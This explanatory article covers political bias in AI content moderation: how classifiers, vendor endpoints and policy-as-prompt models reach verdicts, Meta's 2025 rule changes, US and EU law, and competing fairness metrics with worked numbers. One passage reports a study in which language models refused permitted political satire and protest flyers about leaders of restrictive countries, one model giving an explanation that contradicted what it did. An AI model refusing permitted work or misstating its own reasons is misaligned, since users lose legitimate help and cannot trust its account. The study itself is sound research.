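# Political bias and viewpoint fairness in AI content moderation: whose norms the moderator enforces

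## How an automated moderator reaches a decision

Content moderation means setting and enforcing rules for what people may post on a website. A moderator can delete a post, suspend the account behind it, or take a milder step, such as adding a warning label or limiting how widely the post spreads. Machine-learning classifiers (programs that sort posts into categories) now review posts first on almost all major social media sites, according to *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026). The remaining human moderators mostly review edge cases, hear appeals and label examples to train the classifiers.

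Moderation raises the question of political bias because people who disagree about politics also disagree about which posts go too far. A moderation model, meaning any machine-learning system that judges whether a post breaks a rule, has to apply some standard. When a site's users are divided over that standard, the model's decisions favor one side, even if nobody intended that. Some critics want viewpoint fairness, which roughly means treating posts alike when they differ only in the political side they support or attack. Others want a moderator to enforce each community's own norms, which can be openly partisan, so a moderator cannot always satisfy both groups.

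Sites have long automated moderation with spam filters, lists of forbidden words and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. These tools look for copies and keywords. Software that estimates what a new post means came later. In 2017 Facebook described its use of AI against extremist material as "fairly recent", according to a history by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. A year later Mark Zuckerberg told two US Senate committees that, of the ISIS and Al Qaeda content Facebook removed, AI had flagged 99 percent before any person saw it. When the pandemic cut the human workforce in 2020, platforms relied more on automation, and they continued to do so afterwards. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes the latest step at Facebook and Instagram, a phased move to more advanced AI systems.

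### From post to verdict

Suppose that a reader leaves this comment under a news article: "People who vote for that party are parasites."

A policy written before the comment arrives sets out what the site allows, with definitions, exceptions and examples. Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy bans comparing people to animals, pathogens or other "sub-human life forms" when the comparison targets them for a protected characteristic. These characteristics include race, religious affiliation, caste, disability and sexual orientation, but not party allegiance. The parasite comment therefore does not break this rule, though the same sentence about the followers of a religion would. Meta allows some satire, provided the author is mocking or criticising the offending idea. It also treats certain words as proxies for a protected characteristic, depending on local usage, so the parasite comment could break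 the rule in a country where one party draws nearly all its voters from one ethnic group.

Next, a model reads the comment and produces a score or a verdict. A score is usually a number between 0 and 1 that expresses the model's confidence that the text belongs to some category. The score alone doesn't determine what happens to the comment. Meta (2022) describes two systems, a model that predicts whether a post belongs to a category such as hate speech, and "enforcement technology" that deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to a human reviewer. Two sites could run the same model, get the same score for the parasite comment and treat its author differently.

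A site flags or removes a post when its score passes a threshold, and the site can set several thresholds. Kayyali (2025) explains in *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* that platforms have used hate speech classifiers that send a post to a reviewer at a lower level of confidence and remove it automatically only at a very high one. Coral's *Toxic Comments*, a guide to an early version of comment software for news sites, describes the full process. The site sets a toxicity threshold, which is 0.8 by default. If a comment scores 0.85, the software warns its author, who may rewrite it. If the new version scores below 0.8, the software publishes it at once. If it still scores too high, the software holds it in a queue, where a moderator sees the score and accepts or rejects the comment.

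Users may be able to appeal a decision against them. Who hears the appeal varies, and accounts conflict. Meta states that people make the final decision when users appeal the disabling of their accounts. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that users whom Meta's AI had banned by mistake could often appeal only to more AI. The EFF wants human moderators to decide every appeal, after the user has had a chance to supply context.

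Meta's models learn from reviewers' verdicts. If enough reviewers leave the parasite comment up, later comments like it will probably score lower.

### Three kinds of model

The oldest of the three designs now in use is a classifier trained on labelled posts. Annotators mark thousands of posts as breaking the rule or not, and training adjusts the model until its scores match their labels as closely as possible. After that, the model scores a new comment by its resemblance to the ones annotators marked, and the written rule plays no direct part. The people who wrote the labelling instructions and the annotators who interpreted them set the standard during labelling. Different annotators could have set a different one. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people about comments drawn at random from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had been harassed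 were more likely than others to call a comment toxic.

A moderation endpoint is a vendor's online service that scores a text against categories the vendor has defined. The scores usually come from a trained classifier, but the site using the service did not choose the labels and cannot see them. For almost a decade the best-known endpoint was Perspective, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. It closes on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Under the definition in Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, a comment is toxic if it is uncivil or unreasonable and would probably drive somebody out of the conversation.

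By that definition the parasite comment is a hard case, because it is certainly rude but whether anyone would leave over it depends on who is in the discussion. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found that the annotators used a looser test, because their instructions let them mark a comment as toxic for rudeness alone or for its likely effect alone. They also note that Perspective read each text without its conversation, so it gave a sentence the same score in every community. The score could still change over time, because Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers or a public log. When other researchers rescored a standard collection of text snippets with a later version, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 moved the other way. A site that had kept the same threshold would have been applying a more lenient standard without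 its operators knowing.

OpenAI's endpoint sorts text into thirteen fixed categories. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide defines "hate" by a list of characteristics: race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability status and caste. Hateful content about any other group, such as the guide's example of chess players, counts as "harassment". Voters are not on the list either, so the parasite comment may be harassment but cannot be hate. A site can ignore the harassment category, but it cannot set the endpoint to protect voters as a group or to distinguish an insult against one party from an insult against another. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the company set this standard before the model's September 2024 release, using data from the public internet, partners, users and its own trainers, with expert annotation and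 some synthetic examples. OpenAI tells sites to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, and warns that they may have to reset their thresholds after the continual upgrades it plans.

The newest design, called policy-as-prompt, gives a general language model the written policy and the post and asks whether the post breaks the policy. Meta's Llama Guard takes a list of forbidden categories and labels a post safe or unsafe; OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reads a policy that the site supplies and returns a decision with an explanation. The site writes the standard and can change it by editing the text, without relabelling data or retraining the model. But the site does not control the whole standard, because training shaped how the model interprets words such as "contempt" and "satire". Language models also rank instructions, with the developer's first, so a site's policy is, according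 to Neumann and colleagues, one more instruction in a ranking the site did not set.

### One sentence in three communities

The parasite comment could appear in three places. The first is a debate forum where supporters of rival parties meet under a civility rule that allows attacks on arguments but not on people. The comment directly insults many members and offers no argument, so a moderator there has strong reason to remove it.

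In a supporters' group for a rival party, though, moderators could reasonably leave the comment up, because members came to talk among themselves, the people insulted are absent, and much of the conversation is grumbling about them. The moderators would probably remove the same sentence about their own voters, so their standard is deliberately one-sided. A model that treated both insults alike would be fair between viewpoints but would fail to apply this group's standard.

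In a satire group, the decision depends on who is supposed to be speaking. The line stays if the poster is mocking a pompous columnist by writing in that columnist's voice, but if the poster means it, it is abuse that doesn't belong in the group, and the moderators may well remove it. The wording is the same in both cases, so a model that reads only the sentence cannot apply the group's standard.

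Each group could try to build its standard in at several points:

- In the policy, the debate forum can add voters to the people it protects, and the satire group can write an exception for mockery.
- In the training labels, a group can use its own moderators' past decisions. Coral told news sites that they could work with Jigsaw on a dataset drawn from their own comment history.
- Among a vendor's categories, the supporters' group can act on "hate" and disregard "harassment". Choosing between two scores from one vendor can matter just as much. Discourse, a maker of forum software, gives the case of a friendly message with a swear word in it, which Perspective's standard toxicity model would flag at the default settings and its "severe toxicity" model would not.
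- In the prompt, any of the three can describe itself and its rules in plain language, subject to whatever the developer has put above them.
- With the threshold, the supporters' group can let everything pass except the most extreme posts, though a higher threshold also spares insults against its own members.
- In the review queue and on appeal, a moderator who knows the group can overrule the score.

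### Counting the mistakes

Two rates measure how well a model applies a standard. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the model flags, and the false positive rate is the share of permitted posts that it wrongly flags. According to Google's machine-learning course, raising the threshold for flagging a post tends to produce fewer false alarms and more misses, and lowering it does the reverse.

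In a hypothetical example, the debate forum's moderators read 1,000 comments and judge that 100 break the civility rule and 900 do not.

| Threshold | Rule-breaking comments flagged (of 100) | Permitted comments flagged (of 900) | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 70 | 45 | 70% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 50 | 9 | 50% | 1% |

The higher threshold flags 36 fewer acceptable comments but misses 20 more bad ones. Which threshold is better depends on whether the forum considers it worse to flag acceptable comments or to miss bad ones. The share of all comments that the model flags falls from 11.5% to 5.9%, but that figure doesn't measure how many flags were correct. Overall accuracy can also mislead, because a model that flagged nothing would still be right on 900 of every 1,000 comments. Kayyali warns that a platform can call a classifier "99% accurate" and mean any of several different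 measurements.

Both rates also depend on who decided which 100 comments broke the rule. Suppose 30 of them are insults against one party's voters, the model flags all 30 at the 0.8 threshold, and the supporters' group, shown the same 1,000 comments, would permit them. By the group's standard, only 70 comments break a rule, and the same model with the same scores has caught 40 of them, a recall of 57%. Its false positives rise from 45 to 75, or 8% of the permitted comments.

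A single false positive rate for a whole site can also hide a difference between groups. If 450 of the forum's permitted comments come from the left and 450 from the right, the 45 false positives might include 9 from one side and 36 from the other, for rates of 2% and 8%.

### Two complaints

Conservatives, above all in the United States, complain that platforms silence them by treating ordinary right-wing positions on subjects such as immigration and gender as hate, and by removing posts that would stand if they came from the left. Platforms have changed their moderation under political pressure. Neumann and colleagues note that both X and Meta have cut back enforcement in the name of free speech. In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would require "much higher confidence" before its filters took content down, which is a move from the upper row of the table to the lower one. Meta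 denies that it ever took sides. Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports that the company says everyone on its platforms is subject to the same rules and calls claims of enforcement by political affiliation "baseless".

The opposite complaint is that automated moderation silences minorities and dissenters. The EFF cites suppressed posts from Palestine and systems that repeatedly classify LGBTQ+ material as sexually explicit. Kayyali traces part of the problem to training data. Platforms trained their terrorism classifiers on organisations that the US government had designated as terrorist, a list that included no far-right groups, and probably on a disproportionate amount of Arabic text. Archivists of the Syrian war later helped restore more than 650,000 pieces of human rights documentation that platforms had taken down.

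According to leaked Meta documents, algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic posts 77 percent of the time. Critics of wrongful deletion cite this figure most often, but its meaning is unclear. It could mean that 77 percent of the deletions were mistakes, or that the algorithms deleted 77 percent of all the non-violent Arabic posts they examined. Only the second would be a false positive rate, and it would mean the system was far worse.

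## Who writes the rules: companies, courts and governments

The company that owns a large platform writes the policy its models enforce and can rewrite it overnight. Governments press companies to change their policies, and courts limit how much pressure governments may apply. Meta has the fullest public record of its changes, because it publishes its old rules with the deleted words struck out.

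### What Meta changed in January 2025

On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump's second inauguration, Meta cut down its hate speech policy and renamed it "hateful conduct". In the video *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, Zuckerberg (2025) complained that governments and established media had pushed for more and more censorship, much of it for political reasons. He promised to drop restrictions on speech about immigration and gender that were "out of touch with mainstream discourse" (quoted in PolitiFact's *New Meta policy lets users call LGBTQ+ people 'mentally ill'*). *Meta is rolling back hate speech rules along with fact-checking* (Ortutay, 2025) reported that he named "recent elections" as a catalyst. By its own account, then, Meta changed its rules to follow what it thought was a shift in public opinion.

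Meta's old and new wording differ on these points, among others:

| What the post does | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Calls gay or transgender people mentally ill | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Calls the followers of a religion mentally ill | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Argues that women should not serve in the military or the police | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Calls transgender people "it", or women property | Not allowed | No longer listed |
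| Says "I hate" or "I don't respect" a protected group | Not allowed | No longer listed |
| Compares a protected group to insects, or denies the Holocaust | Not allowed | Not allowed |

A type of post that Meta no longer lists in its rules could still break another clause, but a reviewer or a model would have to find a clause that applies.

Meta justifies the exception for allegations of mental illness by citing "political and religious discourse about transgenderism and homosexuality". A model that applied the new policy perfectly would therefore leave up "gay people are mentally ill" and remove the same sentence about Christians. The change gave people who hold a traditional view of sexuality more room to express it, and removed a protection for gay and transgender users that religious groups kept. The old policy also took a side in a live political dispute, but the opposite one. It counted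 a call to keep women out of certain jobs as "economic exclusion", although the US military kept women out of ground combat posts until the 2010s.

Meta also narrowed its automated filters to focus on illegal and severe material, such as terrorism, child exploitation, drugs and fraud. Zuckerberg said in the video that for lesser violations, the company would wait until somebody reported the post. Most political insults are lesser violations, so a reviewer or a model now examines them only if users report them. This gives more influence to groups that organise their members to file reports.

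The change had defenders outside the president's party. Inserra (2025), a fellow of the libertarian Cato Institute, called it praiseworthy in *Embracing Expression at Meta Requires Changes that Transcend Politics*, while holding that Meta should be free to moderate as it sees fit. The EFF welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused mistakes, and hoped that the lighter rules would apply everywhere and not only to "hot-button U.S. political topics". That hope looks doubtful from the text of the policy, since the new exceptions are largely about those topics.

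### The word "antifa"

A year later Meta tightened a rule that mainly affects the left. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced in a single sentence that the company would remove content about QAnon, a right-wing conspiracy movement, and antifa, the loose left-wing antifascist movement, when it appeared with "content-level threat signals", which the announcement did not define.

The Intercept's *Facebook and Instagram Tighten Censorship Rules for Saying "Antifa"* (2026) reports that internal documents list the kinds of content that can break the platforms' rules when they appear with the word "antifa". Some are obvious, such as a statement about bringing a weapon to an event. Others are much broader and include a picture of a weapon, a reference to vandalism or theft, "military language", or a mention of past violence, including historic wars and battles. Read literally, the rule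 covers a post that likens today's antifa to the soldiers who fought fascism in the Second World War. Penalties range from a hidden comment to the loss of the account.

In September 2025 Trump had signed an order designating antifa a domestic terrorist organisation, and Meta did not answer when The Intercept asked whether it had discussed the rule with the administration. The timing suggests influence but doesn't prove it. Meta had already paired antifa with QAnon in a 2020 policy on movements tied to violence, and its public wording still names one movement from each side. A rule that looks balanced can still fall mostly on one side, depending on how often people use each name and how often they use it harmlessly near a word like "battle". Software can apply such a rule easily because a name and a list of signals are much simpler to detect than intent.

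### New models for the old rules

Meta (2026) said in March that it would deploy more advanced AI over the next few years wherever the new systems consistently outperformed its existing methods, and would rely less on outside contractors. It promised that the shift would not change its Community Standards, the rulebook for its platforms. Its early tests covered scams, celebrity impersonation, stolen accounts and sexual solicitation. On solicitation, the new systems caught twice as many violations as the review teams did, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes. None of the published results concerned political speech. Mistakes are much harder to define there than in scam detection, because people may disagree about whether, for example, a remark about immigrants is hateful.

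Moderation decisions can change even when the written rules do not. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that Meta at first used Google's Gemini, trained its language models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals, and then told employees to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Models from different vendors can judge the same sentence differently, so switching models may change the standard applied in practice. Training on past appeal decisions also preserves the earlier reviewers' interpretation of the rules, including any political leaning they had.

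The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, citing the Financial Times, reports that language models had replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review, and that the company planned to replace more than 90 percent for some types of content by the end of the year.

In November 2026 the Guardian published an account from Meta employees who thought the move was going badly. As Dupré retells it, they described "skeleton teams", some with only half or two-thirds of their former staff, and systems that miss nuance, especially in languages other than English. One employee tried to reach particular teams about a problem and found that those teams no longer existed. bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that some employees suggested an opaque AI system can obscure contentious decisions, and that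 monitoring groups saw restrictions on accounts surge around political events in Brazil, the EU, Turkey and the United States. One group, Repro Uncensored, counted 657 takedowns of Meta accounts between January and June 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025.

The rise is steep, but the figure counts only cases the group recorded, and it would also grow if more users had heard of the group. It does not show how many takedowns were wrong or which side they affected. The employees' testimony is better evidence of confusion inside the company than of bias, because they could see problems in their own work but no one person can see a bias across billions of posts.

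In the denial mentioned earlier, Meta replied that the same rules apply to everyone. It also said that in tests the new systems made, on average, 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans and found 10 percent more actual violations.

Both statements could be true and the system could still have become less fair between political sides. Suppose human reviewers make 1,000 mistakes, 500 on posts from the left and 500 on posts from the right. A model that makes 300 on one side and 570 on the other makes 870 in all, 13 percent fewer, but mistakes have fallen by 40 percent on one side and risen by 14 percent on the other. An average over all kinds of content hides even more, because moderation of scams and nudity can improve a great deal while moderation of political speech gets worse. Meta also didn't give the number of mistakes behind the percentages or say who decided what counted as a mistake.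 If the test judged decisions by Meta's own policy, leaving up "gay people are mentally ill" would count as correct.

Meta reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of the hundreds of billions of items people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. If the total were 200 billion, 0.1 percent would be 200 million items. Most of what people post, such as family photographs, doesn't come close to breaking any rule, so the error rate could be tiny overall but high for posts about Gaza or abortion.

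### What American law lets a state do

In 2021 Texas and Florida passed laws to override the companies' moderation rules. According to *Moody v. NetChoice*, a summary by the free-speech group FIRE, Texas's law forbids platforms with 50 million or more monthly users to moderate posts by viewpoint, while Florida's bars platforms from removing certain users and makes them justify their decisions. Two trade associations, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), sued on the platforms' behalf. According to JURIST's *Supreme Court orders new review of Florida, Texas social media laws* (2024), one federal appeals court upheld an injunction against Florida's law, ruling that the First Amendment protects editorial discretion, but another sided with Texas, holding that content moderation is not speech.

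On 1 July 2024, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court set aside both appeal rulings without deciding whether the laws could stand. The associations had brought facial challenges, which attack a law as a whole and require a court to compare its unconstitutional applications with its legitimate ones. The lower courts had not made this comparison. It was unclear, for example, whether Texas's law also reached services such as Etsy, Uber or Gmail (The Texas Tribune, 2024).

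The majority nevertheless explained how the First Amendment applies to the main feeds of Facebook and YouTube. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a platform makes expressive choices when it uses its own standards to choose and order posts, and that a state may not interfere just because it would prefer "a different mix of messages". On this reasoning, a platform may give its feed a political slant, much as a newspaper may, and a state cannot order it to balance the feed.

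Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, wrote separately that AI might complicate this. She asked whether any human has made an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool simply to remove "hateful" content and a language model determines what is hateful, but she left the question open.

Florida made a version of this argument, unsuccessfully, when its case returned to the trial court. The US District Court for the Northern District of Florida's *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (2026) holds that the First Amendment still applies when people and algorithms curate together, because people adopt the standards and build the algorithms that incorporate them. Judge Robert Hinkle accepted that the way a platform uses the technology could affect how much regulation a court would allow, especially if the platform mainly shows users whatever keeps them engaged. A company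 that writes a detailed policy and has a model apply it therefore seems well protected. A site that buys a vendor's "hate" score and removes everything above a threshold is closer to Barrett's hypothetical, though a person still chose the vendor and the threshold.

Florida's law also requires platforms to apply their standards consistently, which resembles the "same rules for everyone" that Meta promises. Hinkle thought the requirement was probably too vague to enforce, since "consistency is often in the eye of the beholder". He added that a decision made entirely by a pre-programmed algorithm would be hard to call inconsistent. But a classifier can be consistent and still biased, for example if it always misreads one party's slang as abuse.

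Neither law has had a final ruling. In June 2026 Hinkle refused both sides' requests to decide the Florida case without a trial, although he wrote that the law was meant to curb the platforms' "purported liberal bias" and that many of its applications are unconstitutional. An injunction still blocks much of the law. In Texas, NetChoice and CCIA have asked a federal court in Austin to rule against the viewpoint section and other provisions in their *Second Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025). Techdirt's *Judge Says Florida's Social Media Law Is "Literally Impossible" To Obey*, written after the Florida order, says both cases are still moving through the courts.

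The federal government has tried consumer protection instead. In February 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices as well as competition, opened a public inquiry into what it called "tech censorship". It invited users to describe how platforms had banned them, hidden their posts or cut off their income because of their speech or affiliations. The Commission suggested that such conduct might break companies' own terms of service or result from a lack of competition. Under this approach, a platform that openly favours a party does not deceive its customers, but one that promises even-handed moderation and secretly does something else might. The inquiry collects complaints from people who choose to send them, so it cannot show how often platforms treat one side worse.

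### Europe regulates the procedure

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, lets platforms set rules stricter than the law but regulates how they apply them. A platform's terms must explain in clear language how it moderates, including where algorithms make decisions and where people review them. When it removes or demotes a post or suspends an account, it must give the user specific reasons, name the rule or law it relied on, and disclose any use of automation. Users of all but the smallest platforms have at least six months to complain, free of charge, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions on complaints, which cannot be fully automated. A user who loses can take the dispute to a certified outside body. Platforms must engage with these bodies in good faith, but the bodies cannot impose a binding settlement.

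If Meta answered a European user's appeal only with more AI, as banned users elsewhere have described, it would break this law.

American courts might not allow the same duties. In 2022 the appeals court in the Florida case concluded that the state could probably require platforms to publish their standards and announce changes, but not to explain each removal. The Supreme Court later vacated the whole ruling, so the question is unsettled. Explaining every decision to every user is a heavy burden, which American courts can treat as a restriction on the platform's speech.

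The European duties help political balance indirectly. Written reasons and human review can help a user show that a model misread a joke, but they offer little to a user who thinks the rule itself is slanted, unless the rule disregards fundamental rights, which platforms must take into account when they enforce their terms. The Act also requires platforms to report error rates for their automated moderation, and the largest must break the accuracy figures down by official EU language. It does not require a breakdown by political side, which a platform would probably struggle to produce without first classifying its users by their politics.

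### When a government's norms reach the model

Governments also write some rules directly. In the second half of 2025, Meta restricted more than 27 million items for breaking local law, even though they broke none of Meta's own rules. This was down from over 35 million in the first half because of a reduction in automated blocking in Indonesia. These restrictions apply only in the country whose law was broken, so people elsewhere can still see the items.

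A model can learn a state's norms without anyone writing them down. *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing* (Yadav, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used English-language tweets from 2011 to 2020 that were censored in Germany, France, India, Turkey or Russia to train small language models to predict, from the text alone, where a tweet had been censored. The best model scored about 93 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. Most of the German and French cases were hateful or otherwise harmful content, while political posts were the largest group in India and Turkey. A company that trained a moderator on such records, even just to save its reviewers time, would get a model that reproduces the censor's choices without any written rule to inspect.

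General models did much worse without that training. OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged about 53, with 80 for Turkey and 36 for France. These models had not already learned all of each country's censorship rules, though the Turkish result suggests they could predict much of what was censored. The trained models' high scores are also somewhat less alarming because censored tweets repeatedly mention the same people and topics, so a model can learn to spot a name without learning a principle.

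Stronger evidence that state norms can affect general models comes from the Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that Meta funds through an independent trust and whose rulings on individual posts bind the company. Its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models from six companies in March 2026. The researchers asked each model, in English and from an Australian address, to write a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively punish criticism of the authorities, and the other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States) do not. The models refused 34 percent of the requests about the restrictive countries and 14 percent of those about the freer ones.

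Those percentages give an odds ratio of about 3. The Board's statistical model, which accounts for differences between AI models, countries and targets, gives 8.6, with an interval from 2.75 to 27. The interval is wide partly because the sample has only ten countries, but all of it is well above 1. Refusal rates also varied widely between AI models. Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests, while Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16 percent for the freer countries and 59 percent for the restrictive ones. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five requested flyers against Donald Trump but declined all five against Xi Jinping, at one point explaining that it would not write one about any political leader.

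The models may have absorbed the restrictive countries' laws, since some refusals cited Thailand's ban on insulting the king. But this does not explain Taiwan, which strongly protects speech and still had the fifth-highest refusal rate. That suggests some models avoid subjects that are sensitive to China, whatever the local law says. The researchers say they cannot tell whether training data, later safety training or deliberate restrictions produced the pattern. The models showed no such gap when asked for opinions about governments, refusing 41 percent of the time for both groups.

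The study tested what models write, not how they judge posts. A model that will not draft a flyer against the Saudi crown prince might still leave one up, since declining to help and deleting someone else's post are different acts and companies train for them separately. The result makes it reasonable to suspect that a moderator built on the same model would be harder on such flyers, but does not show that it would be.

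The same caution applies to the FTC's second initiative, a policy statement proposed in July 2026 on AI companies that train models to "surreptitiously" produce "ideologically motivated distortions" in answers to factual questions. The statement concerns chatbot answers and does not directly address the removal of posts. The Commission again relies on deception, reasoning that people reasonably expect a factual answer, so a company misleads them if it steers its system towards an undisclosed ideological goal.

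In *Chilling Political Dissent*, a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, Calvert (2026) objects that all but one of the Commission's examples are hypothetical and that "consumers' reasonable expectations" is a vague test. Calvert thinks the Oversight Board found a real problem, while the Commission imagined one. The objection about vagueness is stronger, because a company cannot easily tell in advance which answer to a disputed question consumers would call distorted. But an agency may reasonably warn against a practice before it has documented cases, and the Board's study does not resolve the Commission's concern. The study found that refusals track how a country treats its critics, but it provided no evidence about anyone's motive or about the American left and right.

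On 1 October 2026, in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Oversight Board invited public comments for a report that will offer guidance to the whole industry. The Board asks how language models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when a case should go to a person, and how a model can use context without bias or invented facts. It also asks about languages with little training data and about images, video and audio. Other questions cover what users should be told about a decision, how they can appeal it, and how to test and audit these systems.

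The call does not mention balance between political sides, though the questions on bias and auditing could cover it. The Board is unusually well placed to examine this because Meta has given it early, confidential access to the new enforcement system. Meta's public figures do not count mistakes on political posts separately for each side, and the Board could ask for that breakdown.

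## How political bias in a moderator is measured

Even if Meta published its mistakes on political posts separately for each side, critics could disagree about which figures should be equal for both sides. Someone whose harmless post was removed would ask how often Meta removes each side's harmless posts. A campaign manager might ask only how much of each side's material Meta removes. These are different definitions of viewpoint fairness, and a moderator can satisfy one while violating the other.

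### Five definitions

The table compares two political groups, A and B. P stands for a share, so "P(removed, given permitted and A)" is the share of A's permitted posts that the moderator removes.

| Test | Formula | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Swap test | verdict(post) = verdict(same post with the group names exchanged) | The two names are interchangeable in that post |
| Equal removal rates | P(removed, given A) = P(removed, given B) | Both groups break the rule equally often |
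| Equal false positive rates | P(removed, given permitted and A) = P(removed, given permitted and B) | Someone can say which posts are permitted |
| Equal recall | P(removed, given rule-breaking and A) = P(removed, given rule-breaking and B) | Someone can say which posts break the rule |
| Equal precision | P(rule-breaking, given removed and A) = P(rule-breaking, given removed and B) | Someone can say which removals were right |

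Precision is the share of removed posts that broke the rule. A platform can estimate it by rechecking a sample of its removals, but estimating recall takes more work because the platform must also search the posts it left up. Equal false positive rates matter most to people who follow the rules. If a moderator has lower recall for group A, it leaves up a larger share of that group's rule-breaking posts, so equal recall matters to the people those posts attack.

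Jiang, Robertson and Wilson (2020), in *Reasoning about Political Bias in Content Moderation*, call equal removal rates "independence". Their alternative, "separation", allows the rates to differ only as far as legitimate factors, such as hate speech, explain the gap. If the only legitimate factor is whether a post breaks the rule, separation requires both equal recall and equal false positive rates.

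An auditor can apply these tests to a model's flags or to the final decisions, and the results may differ. *Effects of algorithmic flagging on fairness* (2020), a study of Wikipedia, separates the two because a flag there is not itself a sanction. A model could flag both sides at the same rate while human reviewers uphold more of the flags against one side.

### Changing only the name

*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) formally defines the swap test. A classifier passes if its outputs for a sentence and its swapped version, such as "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight", differ by no more than a set tolerance. To grade a model over many sentences, researchers add up the absolute differences between its raw scores for each original and its swapped versions, and a lower total means a fairer model by this test.

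Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, ran a political version. They took 5,000 news-site comments that annotators had judged harmless and put a short preface before each one, which placed it in a discussion. Only the topic words in the preface changed. Each model then rated the comment's toxicity from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted ratings above a threshold as false positives. Converted from their rates, these are the extra false positives per 5,000 comments, compared with a neutral preface:

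| Model | "Democrats" preface | "Republicans" preface |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19 | 58 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 9 | 53 |

The effect is small, about one comment in a hundred at most, but it goes in the same direction in all three models. The models are old and the researchers tried only one template, so the results are weak evidence about today's systems. The design is strong because it compares two versions of the same comment. If an annotator wrongly judged a comment harmless, the mistake affects both versions equally.

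The weakness of this test is that it assumes the swapped names are interchangeable. *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (2021) argues that whether they are depends on the context of each sentence. "Republicans voted against Obama's health law" becomes false when the party changes, and many insults play on one party's history or nickname and have no equivalent for the other party. A difference in a model's scores for such a pair may therefore be justified.

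A model can also pass a bias test by scoring every group equally harshly. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) reports that Perspective's toxicity score barely changed on average when researchers swapped one religion for another in test sentences. The score changed more when a language model rewrote the sentences freely, so Perspective may have treated all mentions of religion as similarly toxic. Something similar could happen with politics, because a preface about "politics" in general raised false positives in all three models that Wang and colleagues tested.

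The result of a swap test reflects the rule as well as the model. A model that perfectly enforced Meta's rules, which make an exception for calling gay people mentally ill, would fail the test.

### Why equal error rates produce unequal outcomes

Suppose two political groups, A and B, write 1,000 posts each, and 10 percent of A's posts and 5 percent of B's break the rule. The moderator treats both groups alike in the sense that it has a recall of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 5 percent for each.

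| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that break the rule | 100 | 50 |
| Permitted posts | 900 | 950 |
| Rule-breaking posts removed (80%) | 80 | 40 |
| Permitted posts removed (5%) | 45 | 47.5 |
| Total removed | 125 | 87.5 |
| Share of the group's posts removed | 12.5% | 8.75% |
| Share of removals that are mistakes | 36% | 54% |

(The half posts are averages.) The moderator's error rates are identical for the two groups, but members of both can make accurate complaints. A's members lose over 40 percent more posts than B's members do, while most of the removals in B were mistakes and most of those in A were deserved.

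Better engineering would not remove the conflict as long as the moderator makes mistakes. A group's removal rate depends on its base rate, the share of its posts that break the rule:

removal rate = false positive rate + base rate × (recall − false positive rate)

In the example, the removal rate is 5% + 75% × base rate, or 12.5% for A and 8.75% for B. If the error rates are the same for both groups, the removal rates can match only when the base rates match or when recall equals the false positive rate. In the second case, the moderator removes rule-breaking and permitted posts at the same rate, which is no better than removing posts at random.

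A platform could equalize the removal rates only by treating the groups differently. To remove 12.5 percent of B's posts at the same recall, it would have to take down 85 of B's permitted posts, nearly twice as many as before. To lower A's removal rate to 8.75 percent with the same false positives, it would have to let recall for A's posts fall from 80 percent to 42.5 percent.

Precision has a similar formula:

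correct removals per mistaken one = (recall ÷ false positive rate) × (base rate ÷ (1 − base rate))

The first factor is 16 for both groups. The second is 1/9 for A and 1/19 for B, so the moderator makes about 1.8 correct removals of A's posts for each mistake, and about 0.8 of B's. Because the base rates differ, these ratios could match only if the error rates also differed between the groups or the moderator never removed a permitted post.

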